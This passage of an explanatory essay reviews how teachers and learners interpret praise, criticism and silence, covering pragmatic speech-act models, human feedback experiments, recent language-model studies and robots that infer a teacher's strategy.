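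The owner's case shows why the mechanism could matter so much. Suppose Fido can only say "what?", and she responds by again choosing a true word at random. If she says "good" a second time, his belief that the step was the best falls from 1/3 to 1/5, which L1 would have inferred from the first "good" without asking. A third "good" lowers it to 1/9. An open request helps about as much as a round or two of recursion, while the specific question resolves his uncertainty immediately.

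Choosing specific questions takes some computation, though not much. In a grid of 225 squares with four possible steps from each, Fido has 900 questions of the form "is this the right step here?" To find the one that best divides 192 candidate policies, he has to make 172,800 checks, one for each policy on each question. He needs to look further ahead only if he wants the best possible series of questions, and finding that series is again a planning problem.

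People spread the work out in a similar way. *PleaSQLarify* (2026), which uses a speech act model to help people query databases in ordinary language, describes how speakers often start with a minimal description and add detail only as the listener needs it. They then don't have to work out in advance everything that could go wrong.

In evaluative feedback, each step works like a question, because the teacher responds to it, but the learner has to take the step to get the answer. Fido never learned that he was allowed on the flowers, because he would have had to walk on them to find out and he always had a path he knew to be safe. If he could put one paw toward the flowerbed and look at his owner, she could tell him before he walked through it. A robot that can ask before it acts has the same advantage, which matters more when the action could break something. But unlike computation, questions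 take up the teacher's time, and she may lose patience and stop answering.

### Training an interpreter in advance

Designers can also do most of the computation once, in training, so that interpreting a signal later only requires running a neural network. However, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that, unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong, even unlimited computation in advance can't make the best policy quick to follow for every POMDP. A network may still do well on the problems it is given in practice.

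*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to use a teacher's help. It treats the conversation as a POMDP whose hidden state is what the teacher knows. The student was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a fairly small open model, and the teacher was a frozen copy of the same model that could also see the correct answer. The student was rewarded only if it reached that answer within four turns. Training used 2,000 competition mathematics problems with eight conversations about each, for a total of at most 64,000 student turns. The trained student could interpret what a teacher told it without an explicit feedback model or a table of hypotheses.

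One test came from a benchmark in which a simulated user reveals a problem piece by piece. The student had trained only on complete problems.

| Training | Complete mathematics problems | Problems in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 94.4 | 63.7 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 93.2 | 67.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on conversations | 94.1 | 69.9 |

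Training on single answers helped just as much with complete problems but hardly at all with problems given in pieces, so the gain of about 7 points probably comes from handling the conversation better. It closes only a quarter of the gap between the two kinds of problem. The skill also carried over to programming, where the teacher commented on test results, and lasted for conversations of up to ten turns. Cook and colleagues also measured how well the models could predict the correct answer after each of the teacher's comments. A trained model's predictions improved as the conversation went on, while the original model's showed no clear trend.

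The student seldom learned to ask questions by itself, so Cook and colleagues added an earlier stage of training in which they replaced many of its wrong answers with questions. They let the model see the solution while writing the questions, to make them useful. After this stage, the student was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification when a problem came in pieces, and it made far fewer premature attempts at an answer.

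The teacher in this work is not a T1. It reads the conversation and responds to the student's latest attempt, but it isn't designed to work out what the student will infer from each possible comment, and it doesn't change during training. A language model may do a little of this anyway, because the human teachers whose writing it learned from did. The simulated user who reveals a problem in pieces does less, since it only supplies the next piece. The student has learned to interpret a particular kind of helpful comment, but we can't tell from these results whether it could benefit from a teacher who chose comments with its inferences in mind.

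In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models can learn from feedback much closer to a scolding. A newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or other place with five to nine other characters and must complete two errands. The community follows one of 50 arbitrary rules, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take. Nobody tells the newcomer the rule, but whenever anyone breaks it, a red cross appears on the offender for one step. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to run new errands using only the rule it has written down for itself. It succeeds if it finishes both errands without breaking the community's actual rule.

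Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 55.3% of episodes in the place where it had learned and 51.3% in a new one. In the familiar place, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0%, while the four small open models reached at most 3.3%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, it succeeded 90.7% of the time, so the errands themselves weren't the obstacle. Human participants reached 88%, but this figure counts only the best of about four attempts at each rule.

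The crosses are an unusually easy kind of feedback. They follow automatically from the rule, without mistakes or delays, so the community is a T0 that never errs, and the absence of a cross proves that a move was allowed. A learner with a list of the 50 rules could check each of them against every character's move for all 200 steps with at most 100,000 comparisons, which is very little computation. The models had no such list and had to come up with the rule themselves. Reducing the arithmetic in Bayes' rule does not help a learner that never considers the right hypothesis.

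They also learned too little from moves that drew no cross. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that nobody could move within six squares of a character from another group. Over the next 56 steps, it saw others make 173 such moves without a cross, any one of which should have ruled out the belief. Even a learner that expected the community to miss half of all violations would have been over a thousand times less confident after ten of these moves. The model changed its mind only when it received a cross itself. Li and colleagues found that models generally learned most from their own violations, less from other characters' violations and almost nothing from moves that drew no cross.

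Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. Its success rate rose from 0 to 13.7% when it practiced both choosing permitted moves and judging other characters' moves. Practicing only one of these raised it to 2% at best. If they tested each rule three times, as in the main experiment, 13.7% is 7 successes in 51 attempts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The trained model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

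## Checking the models against human teachers and learners

There is good evidence that people use rewards and punishments as messages. The evidence that they choose each message by working out what the learner will infer from it is much weaker, partly because few experiments on feedback have looked for this.

### The virtual dogs

Ho and colleagues ran three sets of experiments in Fido's nine-tile yard. In the first, 39 people gave feedback on every possible step, and 36 of them produced at least one positive reward cycle. In the second, people trained a dog whose improvement followed a script, and they kept rewarding steps along the path even after the dog had walked it perfectly for a week. In the third, which had three versions with 180 people each, the dog (or, in one version, a child) learned from the feedback. People could teach every kind of learner to stay on the path, but only the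 action-signaling learners reliably learned to go into the house. The reward-maximizing learners tended to pace back and forth for more rewards, and the better an algorithm was at maximizing reward, the worse it learned the task.

These experiments separate reinforcement from communication, but they don't test recursion. T0 and T1 both praise right steps and punish wrong ones, so both produce positive reward cycles. In the longer of the scripted experiments, the average reward for a correct step along the path fell from about 0.9 to 0.4, where a biscuit counts as 1, but this doesn't clearly favor T1. A teacher who tracks the learner's beliefs and prefers to give less reward would taper rewards because the dog already knows the route. A teacher who compares each step with the dog's usual behavior, as COACH assumes, would also taper them. Or people may simply think that routine good behavior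 needs less praise. *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required* reports that people find praise more fitting for exceptional acts than for duties.

Another result counts against T1, which is supposed to fit its signals to the learner. People reduced rewards no more for a dog that exploited them than for a dog that was learning well.

### Three learners with the same score

An experiment in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* (Sarin and Cushman, 2023) bears more directly on recursion. In it, 243 people had to guide a learner to one of 64 objects. The objects differed in six features (shape, color, pattern, tone, center and boundary), each with two possible values. The target was worth 100 points and every other object 1, and only the teacher knew which object was the target. On each of 14 trials, the learner picked an object and the teacher rated the choice on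 a five-point scale from "very bad" (−2) to "very good" (2).

The learners were scripted. On trial 1 they picked an object that shared no features with the target. On trial 2 they got the shape right, and on trial 3 the shape and color. Their choices differed only on trial 4, when each again got two features right.

| Learner | Features right on trial 4 | Mean feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Pattern, and shape (also right on trials 2 and 3) | −0.27 |
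| Incidental | Pattern, and color (also right on trial 3) | −0.93 |
| Novel | Pattern and tone (neither right before) | −1.32 |

A teacher following a simple fixed rule would give all three objects the same feedback. A teacher who reports the points would do so because each object is worth 1, and a teacher who plays "warmer" and "cooler" would do so because each object has four features wrong. The average feedback also rose between the first two trials, even though both objects were worth 1, so teachers weren't simply reporting points.

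A T1 who wants to convey as much as possible on each trial should treat the learners differently, but in the opposite order. Sarin and Cushman make this prediction in words, and a small calculation shows where it comes from. Suppose that after three trials the learner's belief is 0.8 in the right shape, 2/3 in the right color and 0.5 in each of the other four right values. It treats the features separately. "Good" doubles the odds of every value the object has, and "bad" halves them. The learner's belief in the whole target starts at 0.033 and changes as follows:

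| Learner | Belief in the target after "good" | After "bad" | Advantage of "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.011 | 0.053 | 4.8 times |
| Incidental | 0.013 | 0.044 | 3.3 times |
| Novel | 0.016 | 0.035 | 2.1 times |

"Bad" is the better reply to all three because most of each object is wrong, and people's average feedback was negative in every case. But "bad" has the smallest advantage with the novel learner, since "good" would confirm two values that this learner was unsure of. With the base learner, "good" would be partly wasted because that learner already knew the shape. This teacher should therefore be gentlest with the novel learner and harshest with the base learner, but people did the reverse.

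Sarin and Cushman's explanation is that teachers first establish common ground because they can't be sure what the learner has understood. A teacher who rewards a learner for keeping the right shape confirms that they agree about shape, and can then move on to another feature. The novel learner gives up both features that it and the teacher had worked out. Sarin and Cushman cite an earlier finding that people who can either question or instruct a pupil ask more questions than an optimal teacher would. On this account, people reason about the learner's beliefs, as in T1, but teach somewhat more slowly to reduce their own uncertainty.

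People's feedback could have other explanations. All three learners had the pattern right, so the comparison is between shape, color and tone. A teacher who simply thinks shape matters more than color, and color more than tone, would give feedback in the same order that people did, without considering the learner. Sarin and Cushman acknowledge that shape and color may be more noticeable than the other features. Choosing the features at random for each learner would remove this problem.

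Teachers may also have been punishing learners for losing features they had previously gotten right. Between trials 3 and 4, the novel learner lost two correct features and the others lost one each. This would explain the novel learner's low mark, but it would explain the difference between the other two learners' marks only if teachers thought it was worse to lose a feature that had been right twice.

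Even the prediction for a T1 who maximizes information depends on how she thinks the learner learns. Suppose she criticized the first three objects and thinks the learner counted each criticism against every feature of the object. The learner would then be least sure of the right shape, because two of the criticized objects had it, and the same calculation would give the order that people gave. But such a learner should have had five features right by trial 4, so the teachers had reason to doubt that their learner worked this way.

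The experiment rules out the simplest fixed rules, but it doesn't establish that people are T1s. Sarin and Cushman did not fit a formal model that could separate these explanations, and they note that six features may have led people to use an easier strategy than they normally would. Because the learners were scripts, the experiment also can't test whether human learners reason like L1.

### Teaching by example

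The evidence is clearer that people consider the learner when they choose examples. Shafto and colleagues tested this with the full version of their rectangle game, in which a teacher marks points on a board to show a learner where a rectangle lies. The computer labels each point as inside or outside. Eighteen of the 73 students acted as teachers, and the main analysis covered trials on which they marked two points.

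After correcting for area, 87% of the teachers' inside points were in the corners of the rectangle, and 97% of their outside points were in the nearest of three bands around it, whereas random examples would be spread evenly. The pedagogical model predicts these choices because two points in opposite corners rule out every smaller rectangle, and a point just outside an edge rules out most of the larger ones that extend past it. The results don't show how deeply the teachers reasoned about the learner, because a single round of such reasoning already favors the corners.

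Forty-four students played the learner and were told that a teacher had chosen the points. When both points were inside the rectangle, the students tended to draw it with the points in the corners, as L1 would. However, a learner who thought the points were a random sample from inside the rectangle would also favor a tight fit, because any particular pair of points is less likely to come from a large rectangle. The learners' drawings are therefore weaker evidence for mutual reasoning than the teachers' choices.

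A newer experiment, reported in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, found that people's examples were simpler than those of an ideal teacher. People made up strings, presented as necklaces, to teach a set of short patterns. To teach 00, 100 and 101, they tended to choose 0010010100, while the pedagogical model rated 1000000101 higher. Adding a penalty for complexity to the model did not fully remove the difference. Still, the model fitted people's choices better than one that scored strings on simplicity without taking the learner into account.

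A teacher who gives feedback can't choose what to comment on, so reasoning about the learner may be harder to detect in feedback than in examples, even if people do it equally well in both cases.

### A lesson that has to start backwards

In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked out how an ideal teacher who plans several steps ahead would train a reward-maximizing dog, and compared people with this ideal. The dog lives on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. It starts on the tile next to the door and returns there whenever it goes through. The teacher has to get it to prefer going right on all four tiles.

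Honest feedback does not work here, because if the teacher praises the dog for going through the door, it keeps doing so and hardly ever sees the other three tiles. She has to discourage it from going home until it has reached the far end, and then reverse those lessons on the way back.

Chuang and colleagues treated this as a planning problem whose state includes the dog's value estimates, and solved it approximately with deep reinforcement learning. Their ideal teacher, who knows exactly how the dog learns, needed 11 steps on average. They also proved that she needs the same number of steps for any discount factor and learning rate if the dogs start with the same preferences, because after any action she can choose a reward that moves that action to any place in the dog's order of preference.

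People found some dogs much easier to train than others. The analysis covered 749 people, who each trained three dogs for up to 40 steps per dog. Everyone could see the dog's current values and its plan on a "brain scanner". About half could also preview how the values would change as they moved the feedback slider.

| Learner | Success with the preview | Without the preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing, discount factor 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% |
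| Reward-maximizing, discount factor 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| Reward-maximizing, discount factor 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Reward-maximizing, discount factor 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Action-signaling, adds up feedback | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Action-signaling, averages feedback | 26.7% | 26.3% |

Successful lessons took people 21 to 25 steps on average, compared with 11 for the ideal teacher. This comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because Chuang and colleagues excluded the 203 dogs that learned, mostly by luck, in fewer steps than the ideal teacher's average, which itself includes lucky runs.

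The far-sighted dogs were again the hardest of the reward-maximizers to train, as expected from the corridor example, where pacing earns reward. The action-signaling learners did poorly in this lesson, which requires the teacher to undo what she has taught, so their results need not contradict those of Ho and colleagues. Suppose she has given the dog +1 three times for a step away from the door. A learner that adds up or averages its feedback needs four signals of −1 before its estimate for that step falls below zero. The dog with a discount factor of 0 needs only one, because its estimate moves 90% of the way toward each new signal.

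The averaging learner uses the same update rule as that dog, except that its learning rate shrinks with experience. The difference between roughly 26% and 50% therefore reflects how quickly each learner forgets earlier feedback, not whether it treats feedback as a message. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people assume a student they can predict and control from one moment to the next. That is plausible, but people might also do better with such a student without assuming anything about it.

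Seeing a signal's effect in advance made successful lessons slightly shorter but did not significantly raise the success rate. The preview shows a teacher how the learner will change after each possible reply, which is much of what T1 has to work out. If people still fail with that information, their main difficulty is probably planning the whole lesson. However, they did not simply follow a fixed rule. When Chuang and colleagues shuffled the order of the feedback each person had given for each step and used it to train 1,000 simulated dogs per person, none of the dogs learned the task.

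The learner can also help its teacher teach. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) tested a learner that models what its teacher believes about it and gives her signals that help correct her mistakes. People taught this learner more informatively and tended to finish successful lessons sooner. They rated its signals the most useful, but did not seem to realize they were teaching it better.

### How people read the feedback they get

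Most of these experiments cast people as teachers. Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava (2023), in *Fostering Human Learning in Sequential Decision-Making*, instead asked whether human learners treat feedback as an immediate reward or as a sign of an action's long-term value. Participants new to the Tower of Hanoi attempted the puzzle, in which the player moves disks one at a time between three pegs to reach a given arrangement, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each person had ten tries with four disks, then five tries with five disks and no feedback. Moves were limited to one and a half times the minimum number needed.

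During the first ten tries, one group saw "good move +2" or "bad move −2" after a move, depending on whether it had brought them closer to the goal. They solved 91.5% of the puzzles, compared with 58% for a group without feedback. On the harder puzzles, after the feedback stopped, they solved 41%, compared with 28%, so some of the skill lasted. Another group could ask for the same feedback in exchange for a small point penalty. They seldom did, and during training they performed about as well as people who got no feedback. A learner designed to ask questions may need to be less deterred by the penalty for asking than these people were.

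Gupta and colleagues then compared four models of how people used the verdicts: people might ignore them, add them to a move's long-term value, add them to its immediate reward, or choose moves by the verdicts alone. When they kept the models simple by letting only eight arrangements of the disks carry rewards of their own, the long-term value model fitted best in all six sets of puzzles by one standard measure and in five of the six by another. When any of the 81 arrangements could carry a reward, the verdicts-only model always fitted best by the second measure, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily.

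The immediate reward model fitted almost no better than a model that ignored the feedback. This is weaker evidence against the reinforcement reading than it looks, because the design of the feedback made the result very likely. The feedback gave 2 points for each step closer and subtracted 2 for each step away, which is nearly a potential-based reward whose potential is minus twice the number of moves left. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that such rewards don't change which policy is best. Someone who treated the feedback as points and planned ahead would therefore move much like someone who ignored it, and the experiment could hardly have told them apart.

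The successful models don't clearly support the communicative reading either. Someone who only pursued the next +2 would fit the model that uses the verdicts alone. Gupta and colleagues also point out that adding feedback to long-term value is mathematically the same as letting it bias the next choice. The verdicts also counted toward each player's score, so they were points as well as information. The experiment shows that people followed good feedback and learned from it, but not how they interpreted it. A better test would use feedback with a positive reward cycle and see whether people repeat the cycle.

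The same ambiguity arises when people learn about fairness. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, participants accepted or rejected unequal offers and got feedback from a Teacher. When the Teacher disliked inequality in either direction, participants began to reject more offers, both those that gave them the smaller share and those that gave them the larger one. They may have inferred the Teacher's view of fairness, or they may have learned which reply to each offer won approval. The study formally models both possibilities. A model of the second kind had already explained reasonably well how people learned to reject offers that left them with less.

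Older research on praise in schools, which Ho and colleagues review, provides better evidence that people interpret feedback as a message. Students took a teacher's praise as a good sign and her criticism as a bad one when they believed she did not know their ability, but took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one when they believed she did.

Bayes' rule can explain the reversal. Suppose a teacher praises success on an easy problem 80% of the time if she thinks the student is weak, and 20% of the time if she thinks he is able. A student who initially considers both opinions equally likely should conclude from her praise that there is an 80% chance she thinks he is weak. If she knows his ability, this is evidence that he is weak, but if she doesn't, he learns from her praise only that he got the answer right. To make this distinction, a learner can't simply collect praise; he has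 to ask why this teacher, knowing what she knows, chose to praise him. The action-signaling learner doesn't do that, because its feedback model depends only on whether an action was right. Ho and colleagues suggest adding the teacher's opinion of the learner's competence to the model.

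## Choosing a learner when the teacher may not fit the model

A designer usually has to choose a learner before knowing who will teach it. Its teachers may behave like T0, like T1 or like neither, and the experiments on feedback don't show which is most common. The learner may therefore assume a different kind of teacher from the one it has, a mismatch called misspecification. If the designer can't rule this out, the next best option is to find out which wrong assumption does less harm.

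### Four pairs of teacher and learner

Milli and Dragan proved that in any game with a shared payoff, a pragmatic learner with a literal teacher does no better than a literal learner with a pedagogic teacher. Write $U(T,L)$ for the payoff that a teacher and a learner can expect together. The full ranking is

$$U(T_1,L_1) \;\geq\; U(T_1,L_0) \;\geq\; U(T_0,L_0) \;\geq\; U(T_0,L_1)$$

The proof needs one line for each sign:

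1. L1 is the best response to T1, meaning that no other learner earns more with her, so L0 can't.
2. T1 chooses her signals with L0 in mind, so she does at least as well with L0 as T0 does.
3. L0 is the best response to T0, so L1 can't earn more with her.

For example, after the owner says "good" or "excellent", Fido either settles for the step he has just tried or keeps searching for a better one. Settling gives him a reward of 3 if the step was the best and −1 if it was merely acceptable. Searching gives him 0. He should therefore settle whenever he believes the probability that the step was the best is above 1/4. After "good", L0 puts that probability at 1/3 and L1 puts it at 1/5, so L0 settles and L1 keeps searching. Both settle after "excellent".

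| | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| T1 | 1.0 | 1.125 |

L0 stops whatever it hears, so it averages (3 − 1)/2 = 1 with either teacher. L1 stops only after "excellent", and then always earns 3. T0 says "excellent" after a quarter of all steps and T1 after three eighths, so L1 averages 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 with T0 and 3 × 3/8 = 1.125 with T1.

The same proof works for any two neighboring depths, so L2 with T1 does no better than L1 with T2. It also holds for many kinds of irrational teacher, as long as T1 does no worse with L0 than T0 would.

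The ranking, however, assumes that the learner makes the best use of its belief. Suppose that Fido only has to guess whether the step was the best, scores 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, and picks each answer with the probability he gives it. With T0, L0 is then right 67% of the time and L1 70%, so the last comparison in the ranking no longer holds. The best guess after "good" is always "acceptable". L0 makes that guess two thirds of the time and L1 four fifths of the time, so L1's overconfidence happens to make up for its random guessing. If both learners always chose the more likely answer, both would be right 75% of the time.

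The theorem's condition on the teacher can also fail. For example, if two words each fit their own kind of step 90% of the time, a T1 with a sharpness of 0.5 picks the fitting word only 75% of the time. L0 is then right less often with this T1 (75%) than L1 is with T0 (90%), even if both learners choose the likelier answer. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which excludes teachers who get worse by trying to teach, but some real people may be such teachers.

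### What a wrong choice costs

A designer chooses the learner but not the teacher, so the useful comparison is between two learners with the same teacher. In the table, L1 does 0.25 worse than L0 when the teacher is T0 and 0.125 better when the teacher is T1. L1 is therefore the better choice only if the probability that the teacher is T1 is above 2/3.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the first of these losses is larger. If stopping at the best step gave a reward of 2.2 instead of 3, both learners would behave as before, but the first loss would be 0.05 and the second 0.225. L1 would be the better choice whenever the chance of a T1 was above about 18%.

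The ranking implies that L0 has the better worst case. With either teacher, L0 earns at least $U(T_0,L_0)$, while L1 may earn as little as $U(T_0,L_1)$. This matters more to someone who needs a guarantee than to someone who has a good estimate of how people will teach.

### People who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on walks that 60 people took across a grid for the 2016 study by Ho and colleagues. The grid had tiles of three colors, and each color was either safe or dangerous, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own walk. The other group knew that a learner would see their walk and then cross a different grid, and that they would also earn money for the learner's points.

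A literal and a pragmatic robot each inferred the most probable reward function from the walks. As the theorem predicts, the literal robot did significantly better with people who were trying to teach than the pragmatic robot did with people who were not. But when both robots watched people who were trying to teach, the literal robot was also slightly, though not significantly, more accurate. The pragmatic robot should have had a clear advantage there. It did have one when Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated T1s, so the problem was that real people differ from T1. This was true even though Milli and Dragan used the T1 settings that Ho and colleagues had found to match human demonstrations best.

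One possible explanation is that some people in the teaching group weren't really teaching. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people in the first group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model only 70% of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

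They also tried a model in which a person may switch between the two ways of acting from one step to the next. The best single rate for the whole group was an even split, and the pragmatic robot was still right 97% of the time with simulated teachers who acted at that rate. When each person had a separate rate, its accuracy fell to 90% again. Differences between people therefore seem to hurt the pragmatic robot more than inconsistency that everyone shares.

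This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one. People must depart from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify. One clue is that adding just 1% of the literal model to the pedagogic one, or the reverse, greatly improved the fit to the teaching group. Each pure model probably gives almost no probability to some of the steps people took, and a few such steps can ruin an inference that depends on the model being right.

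### Predicting the teacher and inferring the target

Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot the mixed model, which predicts people better, but the robot's accuracy did not improve. They point out that a model can predict behavior better and still be worse for inference. Predictive accuracy is the probability a model assigns to the teacher's signals given the target. Inferential accuracy is the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to the target given only the signals.

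The proof uses an abstract example with two hypotheses and three kinds of data. We can read the hypotheses as a step being right or wrong, and the data as praise, silence and scolding. Suppose a trainer answers three right steps with two praises and one silence, and six wrong steps with two silences and four scoldings. Two models assume that she never scolds a right step or praises a wrong one, and differ only in how they treat silence.

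| | Silence after a right step | Silence after a wrong step | Probability of the trainer's nine signals | Probability of the truth, given the signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4 times that of B | 0.125 |
| Model B | 1/3 | 2/3 | | 0.148 |

For the last column, the learner starts with a belief of 0.5 that any given step is right. Praise and scolding then leave no doubt in either model, so only the three silences count. In model A, silence is uninformative, and the probability of being right about all three is (1/2)³. In model B, silence makes a wrong step twice as likely as a right one, which gives 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3. Model B is the worse predictor and the better guide to the target. (The published proof has one factor of 2/3 too many for model B, which would reverse the result, but the claim holds once we correct it.)

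The example works because the learner's prior is wrong. The learner assumes that half the steps were wrong, when two thirds were, and model B's mistake about silence happens to compensate. If the learner starts with the correct prior of 1/3 that a step is right, model A does better on both counts, scoring 0.148 on inference to model B's 0.128.

A model that predicts feedback more accurately may not infer the target more accurately, even when its prior is right. Suppose an owner uses "good dog" and "well done" interchangeably, and a model badly misjudges how often she uses each. It will predict her words poorly, but its inferences will be unaffected, because both phrases give Fido the same information. A much smaller error about when she stays silent could mislead him. A designer who has recordings of people teaching known targets should therefore compare feedback models by how often they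 recover the target. Milli and Dragan note that fitting a model directly for this purpose is harder, because the denominator in Bayes' rule sums over every hypothesis.

### What carries over to praise and scolding

The human data in this test are all demonstrations, with no rewards or punishments. The theorem still applies to teaching by reward and punishment if the learner doesn't want the rewards for their own sake, because rewards and punishments can then be among the teacher's actions in a game with a shared payoff. The difference between predicting and inferring also carries over to this kind of teaching.

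The result that a literal robot did at least as well with people who were teaching may not carry over to evaluative feedback. The task determines how a literal demonstrator acts but not how T0 gives praise, and each rule a designer might choose for T0 leads to a different L1. Experiments on feedback also give little reason to trust the usual T1. The people in Sarin and Cushman's study were harshest with the learner that an information-maximizing teacher would have treated most gently, so an L1 that expected such a teacher could have misinterpreted their criticism.

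I expect a pragmatic learner to go wrong most easily when interpreting silence. With the owner who only praises or stays silent, one silence lowered L0's belief in a step from 0.25 to 0.14 and L1's to 0.04. If she is really a T0, L0's figure is correct. After a second silence, the correct figure is 0.08 but L1's is 0.005, so L1 will hardly ever try that step again.

A teacher and learner who reason equally deeply can also start out disagreeing about what the signals mean. Wang and colleagues proved that a sharpness above 1 magnifies such differences. Four rounds of reasoning at a sharpness of 2 turned a 55% bias in the use of a biscuit into 96% certainty. If Fido has the direction of the bias wrong, he will be 96% certain of the wrong meaning.

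Deeper reasoning alone doesn't have this effect. When Wang and colleagues altered 3% of the entries in one party's table at a sharpness of 1, pairs that ran the full recursion communicated better than pairs that stopped after one round. But both parties reasoned to the same depth, so these simulations aren't evidence about L1 with T0.

### Whether a pragmatic robot leaves people more control

Lazarski and Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot responds more to what a person does. They argue that this gives her more control over the outcome, whether or not the robot's model of her is accurate.

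The block-building example is a good test of that argument. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one of them on top. Suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.1 to the low shape.

| Her block | Literal robot's block | Result | Pragmatic robot's block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Top | Tall | Side | Low |
| Top | Side | Tall | Side | Tall |

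Only the pragmatic robot lets the teacher have either shape, because it makes the same move every time and her move determines the result. The literal robot changes its move in response to hers, which cancels her choice.

The payoffs, scored as before at +1 or −1 per block, still follow the theorem. If one person in ten wants the low shape, the payoffs are 2.0 for T1 with L1, 1.8 for T1 with L0, 1.8 for T0 with L0, and 1.1 for T0 with L1. The last figure is low because a T0 teacher who wants the tall shape doesn't care where her own block goes. Half the time she puts it at the side, and the pragmatic robot then completes the low shape.

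So the claim about control is true of the shapes she could get, but it holds for the shape she does get only if she knows that a block at the side now means "low". If she learns this after a few games, the pair goes from 1.1 to 2.0, which is more than it can get with the literal robot. Each game before that is 0.7 worse than with the literal robot and each game afterwards is 0.2 better, so it takes three and a half later games to make up for each early one. With a starting belief of 0.3 instead of 0.1, each early game is only 0.1 worse and each later game is 0.6 better, so the pair makes up the loss almost at once.

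The average also doesn't show how unevenly the literal robot serves people. Anyone who wants the low shape scores 0 with the literal robot in every game, however carefully she plays, and 2 with the pragmatic robot. A designer who worries about a machine that some users can never correct has a good reason to accept a lower average.

This reason is weaker in ordinary lessons with praise, because the owner can usually repeat herself. Suppose Fido gives the right step a probability of only 0.01, and his owner praises 90% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones. If she praises that step each time he tries it, L0's belief that it is right rises to 0.45 after two praises and 0.88 after three. A literal learner can be slow to correct, but more feedback can still correct it unless it never tries the step or has ruled it out from the start.

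Milli and Dragan also want people to be able to steer a robot, but they suggest that designers could make it easier to teach rather than more pragmatic. Simpler robots might be better if people can predict them. The disagreement is about which robot's behavior people find easier to learn. Neither paper can settle that, since one used recorded demonstrations and the other used calculations, and neither let people teach a robot and watch what it did.

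### Working out what kind of teacher it is

A learner need not commit to one kind of teacher, and people don't seem to. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, cite an experiment in which listeners interpreted prices and times more precisely when a "nerdy" character stated them. Mayn reports in a dissertation that people quickly form an impression of how pragmatic a particular speaker is, and that they may put less effort into inferring what she implies when they don't think she is competent or cooperative. This is sensible because the effort can mislead a listener if the speaker didn't choose her words cooperatively, as Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues point out in *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*.

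Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, gave a robot the same ability. It holds a joint belief over the target and the teacher's strategy, $\varphi$, and updates both with every signal. In the notation for feedback:

$$P(\pi^*, \varphi \mid h_t) \propto P(f_t \mid s_t, a_t, \pi^*, \varphi)\; P(\pi^*, \varphi \mid h_{t-1})$$

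I-SABL applies the same idea to a trainer's silences. Here $\varphi$ can also be the choice between T0 and T1.

Suppose Fido thinks the owner who says "good" or "excellent" is equally likely to be T0 or T1. After the first "good", he believes with probability 3/11, or 0.27, that the step was the best. That is above 1/4, so he stops, just as L0 would. He should start to behave like L1 once he is more than two thirds sure that she is T1.

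Fido will be slow to learn from her words alone whether she is T0 or T1. T1 says "excellent" after 37.5% of steps and T0 after 25%, so if she is T1, he will need about 18 comments to get from even odds to two to one in favor of T1. If he also finds out afterwards which steps were best, he will need about 11. In a short lesson, the joint learner may therefore never act differently from L0.

In Losey and O'Malley's example, a robot sorts screws into short and long. The user points to one short screw at a time. Some users tend to pick the longest of the short screws, which is the most informative choice, and others pick a short screw at random. Across 100,000 simulated users, the robot with a joint belief made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed everyone used the same strategy. When 90% of users were informative but the robot began by giving the two strategies equal odds, it eventually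 sorted as well as a robot that knew each user's strategy. A robot that never revised the initial odds did worse than one that assumed everybody was informative.

In a harder test, simulated users demonstrated routes on a grid, using strategies that varied along a continuous scale. Some also made errors that no strategy in the model could explain. As these errors increased, the robot's estimates of the users' strategies got worse, but the routes it learned stayed about as good as those of a robot that knew the true strategy. This is encouraging, given how Milli and Dragan's robot fared with real people. However, the simulated errors were random, and real people's errors may not be. Losey and O'Malley also assumed that a user's strategy never changes. They suggest letting the robot gradually forget old evidence, which would help with trainers who praise less as the lesson goes on.

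The hidden quantity can also be the teacher's depth of reasoning. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat people's mistakes as the result of stopping a calculation early, instead of as random noise around the right answer. Each person or group has a distribution over budgets, and in a speech act model the budget is the number of rounds of recursion. Considering several budgets takes hardly any extra computation, because a learner must compute the first and second rounds to reach the third.

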